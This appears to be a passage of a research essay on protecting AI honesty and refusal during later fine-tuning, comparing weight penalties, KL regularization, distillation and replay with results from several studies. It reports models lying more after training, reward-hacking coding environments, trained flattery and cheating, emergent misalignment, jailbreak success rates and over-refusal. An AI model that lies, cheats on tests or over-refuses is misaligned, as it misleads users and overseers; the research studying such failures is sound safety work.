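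Honesty also declined after training that did not reward misconduct. After reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing, the rate of lying on MASK rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one version of the model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in another. After training in coding environments that rewarded cheating, the rates were 29.4% and 20.0%, respectively. The bug-fixing results come from one run per version, so the increases are only suggestive, but a regularization penalty meant to protect honesty would need to prevent this kind of loss.

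After a control run that rewarded only harmless answers, the models kept one invented preference more reliably than the other. They still chose the listed cheeses at least 90% of the time, but their preference for American companies, which had been almost as strong, ended anywhere between 19% and 89%. In one version of the constitution, loyalty to America was the stated reason for preferring the cheeses, so the cheese preference persisted while the value meant to support it weakened. Cheese choices drawn from that model would have been poor protected examples for its loyalty to America. This is a single pair of preferences, and a list of twelve cheeses is easier to memorise than a view about a whole country, but many narrow habits differ from values in the same way.

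### From sampled behaviour to new situations

Premise 4 is that keeping the weights behind sampled behaviour also keeps the value in new situations. Some results from editing weights support it. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that make models lie on instruction. They gave each model 25 general-knowledge questions, or a similar number of true-or-false statements, with instructions to answer truthfully and then falsely. They scored each weight by its size times the difference in its input's activity between the two conditions, and rescaled the top 4% in each matrix. Across five models told to lie on new questions, the average rate of honest answers rose from 63.0% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. The edit also worked on single-message prompt formats that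 had not been used to choose the weights.

A small sample is therefore enough to identify weights that affect honesty well beyond that sample. But a rival selection rule picked almost entirely different weights and still raised the averages to 76.6% and 72.3%. If separate sets of weights can each change how often a model lies, fixing one set would not stop training from changing this through another. An earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), also made a lying model answer honestly by intervening on just 46 attention heads. Both studies concern lying on command, where honesty conflicts with following the instruction, and neither trained the model further.

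How far a trained behaviour spreads may depend on which of the model's characters it was trained in. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, such as flattery and cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts. A behaviour spread more to other prompts when the model's internal states under the training prompt were closer to those of the default assistant. The correlation between distance from the default and how much the behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that all of a model's characters share a default one. Examples from ordinary conversation might protect honesty widely if it belongs to that shared part, but if a model is honest only in the role of a careful assistant, they might not protect it when a customer assigns another role.

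None of these experiments used an importance-weighted penalty, so premise 4 is still untested for honesty. The evidence makes the premise plausible for lying on command and admitting ignorance, but doubtful for anything as broad as character.

### A fair test for honesty

A direct test would measure importance on a model's honest answers, train the model on an unrelated skill, and then tempt it to lie in ways not used to measure importance. MASK includes six kinds of temptation, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists: lying about well-known facts, lying about facts given in the prompt, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods, and writing disinformation. Researchers could measure importance on three kinds and test on the other three, then swap the two groups. Doubling down builds on the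 well-known facts, so those two kinds belong in the same group. Facts given in the prompt are especially useful because the model needs no stored knowledge to answer honestly.

The later training should have a legitimate purpose, such as bug-fixing, but still be a kind that may make the model lie more. The researchers would have to measure the model's beliefs again after this training and score only the questions on which its beliefs had not changed.

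The comparison also needs a skill that starts out as strong as the model's honesty. An invented cipher would be better than arithmetic, because a model learns arithmetic throughout pretraining but learns to resist temptation mostly at the end. Researchers should teach the cipher just before the test, with as many examples as the honesty training used, until the model succeeds equally often at both. The model should also be about equally certain of its answers in both, since the Fisher information shrinks as certainty grows. Longer messages and unfamiliar formats would then test the cipher on new cases, as unseen temptations do for honesty. Researchers should score both behaviours by their average over fixed prompts, because taking the best of many prompts for the cipher would make the skill look more durable than it is.

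Comparing four versions of the later training would separate the possible explanations: no penalty, a uniform penalty, a penalty with the measured importance scores, and one with the same scores shuffled among the weights. Testing each penalty at several values of λ would let researchers compare honesty at equal performance on the new task. They would also need repeated runs, because the effect could be small relative to the noise. If later training raised the lying rate by five points and a penalty prevented half of that rise, the benefit would be 2.5 points. With 500 test questions and a lying rate near 20%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same size.

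If the measured scores beat the shuffled ones only on the three familiar temptations, while the cipher survived in both familiar and unfamiliar formats, premise 4 would have failed for honesty but not for a comparable skill. If honesty and the cipher held up equally well, the case for treating values as a special problem would be much weaker.

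## Preserving behaviour directly instead of weights

Importance-weighted penalties restrict weights, but what a developer wants to keep is behaviour, and a penalty can measure that directly. The simplest way is to run the original model and the model in training on the same prompts and add the divergence between their outputs to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

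KL regularization penalises the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the trained model's outputs on a chosen set of prompts. The weights can move any distance without penalty, as long as the outputs on those prompts stay the same. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises an estimate of the same divergence, which is calculated once, at the original weights, and uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

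### Measuring the change instead of estimating it

In the earlier one-weight example, the model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time, and a new task pulls against refusal with a constant force of 0.01. At λ = 1, EWC let the refusal rate fall to 4%. With KL regularization, the restoring force equals the drop in the refusal rate, so the weight stops moving when the rate has fallen to 98.9% and the restoring force reaches 0.01. KL regularization has no importance scores that can go out of date, because it measures the current model at every step.

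The difference is larger when training builds a new pathway, as in the example with the product of two tiny weights. When that pathway cuts refusals from 88% to 12%, the EWC penalty is about 0.00004, but the actual divergence is 1.52. An output penalty resists this change even if nobody knew in advance which weights would cause it.

KL regularization has its own weakness, which is that its restoring force is limited. In the first example, the force never exceeds 0.999λ because the refusal rate can't fall below zero. A new task that pulls harder than that will eventually end the refusals, whereas EWC's restoring force keeps growing as the weights move further from their old values.

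### Distillation and replay

Distillation trains a model to match its earlier version. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used it for image classifiers whose old training data was no longer available. They ran the original network on the new task's images, recorded its probabilities $p_i^*$ for the old classes, and trained the network to reproduce them while it learned the new labels:

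$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \lambda\sum_i q_i^*\log q_i \qquad\quad q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The same rescaling turns $p_i^*$ into $q_i^*$. They set $T = 2$, which gives small probabilities more weight. A refusal with probability 0.999 would count as 0.969.

Li and Hoiem acknowledged that the new images may be a poor sample of the old task. Alssum and colleagues got good results with a version that matches the model's last internal states on the new data, even though maths problems seem an even poorer sample of harmful requests. After maths training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.7% and maths accuracy was 20.4%, compared with 24.8% accuracy under plain training.

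Replay uses stored examples instead. Supervised replay adds the ordinary training loss on old prompts and good responses. Dark experience replay (DER), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stores the logits $z$ that the old network produced and penalises the squared distance from them. One formula covers both, with $h_\theta(x)$ for the current logits:

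$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

Setting α to zero gives supervised replay, setting β to zero gives DER, and using both terms gives DER++. The logits record how the old network ranked all the alternatives, not just the right answer. Matching them also avoids the problem with very certain refusals, because the restoring force depends on how far a logit has moved, not on its probability. In the one-weight example, the logit would fall by only 0.005 at α = 1.

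Buzzega and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks and didn't give the network labels showing which task an image came from. Synaptic intelligence and a version of EWC both reached 19.5% accuracy, about the score of a network that recognises only the last two classes. Replaying 200 stored images raised accuracy to 44.8%, and DER raised it to 61.9%. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that importance scores from early tasks become unreliable later. On scrambled digits, however, EWC scored 75.8%, ahead of supervised replay with 200 images (72.4%) but behind DER (81.7%).

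### What later training needs

| Method | Needed from the old model | Examples needed during later training |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Anchor and importance scores | None beyond the new task |
| KL regularization | The old model | Protected prompts, or only the new task's |
| Learning without forgetting | Its outputs on the new task's data | None beyond the new task |
| Supervised replay | Nothing | Stored prompts and responses |
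| DER | Its logits on stored examples | Stored prompts and responses |

EWC needs no safety data during later training, but this is less of an advantage for refusal because the data is easy to get. Public lists of harmful requests exist, and anyone with a released model can run it on these requests and save the refusals. A company that runs a fine-tuning service already has its own safety data. The advantage is greater for behaviour whose examples are private or hard to collect.

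Replay also does not always need less storage than EWC. Full logits for 500 responses of 200 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 128,000, take about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, close to the 32 gigabytes that EWC needs for a model with eight billion weights. Keeping the old model and recomputing its logits avoids storing them but requires extra computation.

### Good responses or old outputs

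Replay can help by training the model on good responses or by holding it to its old outputs. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested the two separately. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on Python code, German-language summaries and science questions, one after another. They mixed the same 500 stored examples into each task's 5,000: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. Switching α and β on or off gave four kinds of training.

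The table shows results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. ASR is based on 240 HarmBench requests, and over-refusal on 500 difficult but harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
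| Logit distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay brought Mistral's attack success rate 51.1 points below the original model's but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Logit distillation lowered attack success rate by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. A control run that mixed in the stored examples but computed no loss on them stayed within 3.3 points of plain training, so the large differences come from the losses.

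Supervised replay made Mistral much more likely to refuse harmful requests than it was originally. The original model answered over half of them, but after replay the ASR was 1.0%. This is closer to fresh safety training than to preservation, because the stored responses came from a public dataset and not from Mistral. Distillation is the better test of preservation, and it kept both models close to their original behaviour.

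That was not always an improvement. The original Llama refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless prompts. Plain training cut this to 11.1% but greatly increased ASR, while distillation left it at 74.9%. XSTest shows new over-refusal on Llama more clearly, because the original model refused only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in that test. The figure rose to 24.9% with supervised replay and 10.5% with both losses, but was 4.5% with distillation alone.

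Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain training in all six possible task orders. ASR rose in every one, but the amount depended heavily on the order. Mistral ended between 57.9% and 76.2%, and Llama between 19.6% and 52.1%. Both models ended highest when the science questions came last. When Llama trained on those questions first, its ASR rose only to 10.4% after that task. With both losses, ASR ended below the original model's in all six orders for both models, averaging 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama.

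The over-refusal did not show up in task scores. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. Storing equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised ASR by 1 to 6 points in the two orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried on Mistral with both losses.

### The refusal direction as a proxy for refusal

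Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also checked whether a model stays safe when its refusal direction stays the same. At each stage, they extracted the direction again and measured its cosine similarity to the original model's.

| Training | Mistral similarity | Mistral ASR | Llama similarity | Llama ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
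| Logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Mistral, plain training and supervised replay rotated the direction by similar amounts, but one model answered most harmful requests and the other answered almost none. A developer therefore can't tell from a large rotation whether the model has become safer or less safe.

Training Mistral with both losses provides stronger evidence against protecting a value through its internal representation. The direction and its length barely changed, but ASR fell by 45 points and over-refusal rose by 47.5. A penalty on changes to the direction would have stayed close to zero. The change in behaviour must have come from something the direction doesn't capture, such as how strongly later layers respond to it, or a separate mechanism for refusal.

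Llama provides some evidence that a model can come to refuse through a different mechanism after training. Removing the original model's refusal direction from its internal states eliminated 69% of its refusals. After supervised replay, removing the new model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%, compared with 71% after distillation. Lewis's glass similarly stays fragile while one structure replaces another. A penalty that preserved the old direction could therefore resist training that makes a model safer. But the test used one layer per model and 60 prompts, so a different layer or direction may still account for most of the refusals.

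An importance-weighted penalty protects behaviour even less directly, because it limits changes to weights, which may preserve the internal states that produce refusals. Like a fixed direction, it can still work, but a developer has to test behaviour to find out whether it did.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether similar methods stop narrow training from spoiling a model's behaviour in general, not only its refusals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects.

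KL regularization is applied here to the training data itself. With LoRA this takes little extra memory, since switching off the adapter gives back the original model. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal states. The persona-vector method adds an "evil" direction to those states during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompts. Interleaving mixes in harmless instruction-following examples, here in an amount equal to 5% of the training data.

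In their best version of interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues chose these examples by comparing the original model with deliberately misaligned ones. If $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ is the misaligned models' average loss on an example and $\ell_{\text{good}}$ the original model's, they ranked examples by

$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{bad}}-\ell_{\text{good}}}{\ell_{\text{good}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε prevents very small losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the original model but not to a misaligned one. They removed refusals from the selection because these made the trained model's answers less coherent.

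The first three columns below are averages over the four datasets. "Narrow" is the share of bad answers on the subject of the training data, which measures whether the model still learned what the data taught. The last column is accuracy on a separate task with harmless data, arithmetic in which plus and times swap meanings.

| Defence | Misaligned elsewhere | Incoherent | Narrow | Swapped arithmetic |
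|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL regularization | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

KL regularization and the persona vector both reduced broad misalignment by over 90%, but the model also learned less from the data. Selected interleaving reduced misalignment as much without reducing learning, and Kaczér and colleagues rate it best overall. In a reinforcement-learning test on school maths with a smaller model, accuracy was 91.3% with 5% interleaving, about the same as the 90.7% without a defence. The persona vector, at the same strength as above, cut accuracy to 38.3%, well below the untrained model's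 66.3%.

KL regularization's failure on swapped arithmetic shows the danger of measuring change on the new task's own prompts. The original model assigns high probability to the ordinary answer, so the penalty discourages the change the customer wants. But KL regularization didn't prevent all new learning. On questions in Faroese, where the original model scored zero, accuracy reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

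A score of zero is still surprising, because λ was only 0.1. If the divergence was measured from old outputs to new, as in the formula at the start of this section, the best compromise would give the new answer 1/1.1, or 91%, of the probability. The researchers may have measured it in the other direction, which puts a much heavier penalty on any token to which the old model gave almost no probability. The penalty may also have slowed learning so much that a single pass over the data was not enough.

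LDIFS probably failed because its penalty was too weak. It hardly changed any of the results, even at the largest strength tested, whereas Alssum and colleagues protected refusal well with a similar penalty on internal states.

In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ranking was less clear. Average misalignment was 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with selected interleaving, 2.8% with KL regularization and 0.6% with the persona vector. Using answers written by the original model gave 5.1% misalignment and kept incoherence below 2%, compared with nearly 8% for selected interleaving. This method is easy to copy because it needs only prompts and the original model. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the study didn't test EWC.

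### Holding a few refusal words in place

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, penalise changes in the logits of only "I", "cannot" and "can't", which are common in refusals. They compare the old and new logits at every position in the new training data, so they need no safety examples. After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 23.7% of test prompts without the penalty and 2.9% with a penalty on "I" alone. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 62.3% and 0%. Each training step took about a third longer with the penalty.

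It is unclear why this works. Holding the logit of "I" constant doesn't fix its probability, because training can still raise the logits of other words. Bach and Tran also found that randomly chosen tokens improved safety, so part of the benefit may come from keeping outputs generally close to the original model's.

### Prompts outside the sample

An output penalty directly measures changes in behaviour only on the prompts it uses. If training changes how a model answers harmful requests in Zulu and all the protected prompts are in English, the penalty can stay at zero. EWC's penalty may still limit the change, because it restricts changes to weights that the two languages share. This is the best reason to think that protecting weights could generalise further than protecting outputs, though nobody has compared how well the two generalise in this way.

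Methods that use only the new task's data depend even more on what that data contains. When 10% of the maths training examples were harmful, the distillation method that Alssum and colleagues adapted from learning without forgetting kept ASR at 2.7%. At 20%, its ASR rose to 55.6%, while that of DER, which had stored safety examples, stayed at 3.5%. With 10% harmful data, DER kept ASR at 3.5% even with only 50 stored examples, compared with 2.3% with 250. However, at that same 10% level, DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% for the distillation method.

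Sampling is even harder for honesty because stored honest answers can go out of date when the model learns new facts. A penalty that holds the model to those answers would then make it contradict what it has learned. Like EWC, output penalties also preserve any faults the model shows on the protected examples.

### Combining outputs and importance weights

The two approaches have different gaps, so using both makes sense. An output penalty could preserve behaviour on the prompts that matter most, while an importance-weighted penalty limits drift on everything else. λ could then be smaller than EWC would need alone, so the weights could change more to learn the new task.

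Refresh learning, another method that Alssum and colleagues tested, combines replay with Fisher information. Before each ordinary training step, it takes a small step that makes the model slightly worse on the current examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma F^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \text{noise}$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ comes from the safety training, so dividing the updates by it makes the largest changes to the weights that matter least for safety. The attack success rate was 0.2% or lower after all three tasks, slightly better than DER, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4% under plain training to 87.3%. There was no run with the same replay but without the Fisher step, so it is unclear how much the importance scores contributed.

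The full *SafeAnchor* method adds KL regularization and replay to its projection, and needed replay after only 3 of 15 rounds of training. Measuring the KL divergence from the old outputs to the new gave a safety score 1.8 points higher than measuring it in reverse. However, the KL penalty compares each model with the one from the previous domain, so small losses can still accumulate, as they can when EWC moves its anchor.

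The same experiment also shows that replay doesn't always outperform other methods. Mixing 10% safety data into each domain's training gave Llama a safety score of 64.8, better than EWC's 52.1 but well below the 79.6 of strict projection alone. Two-thirds of the safety score comes from truthfulness and social bias, which examples of refusal may do little to protect. Replay may therefore have preserved refusal well but the other two poorly.
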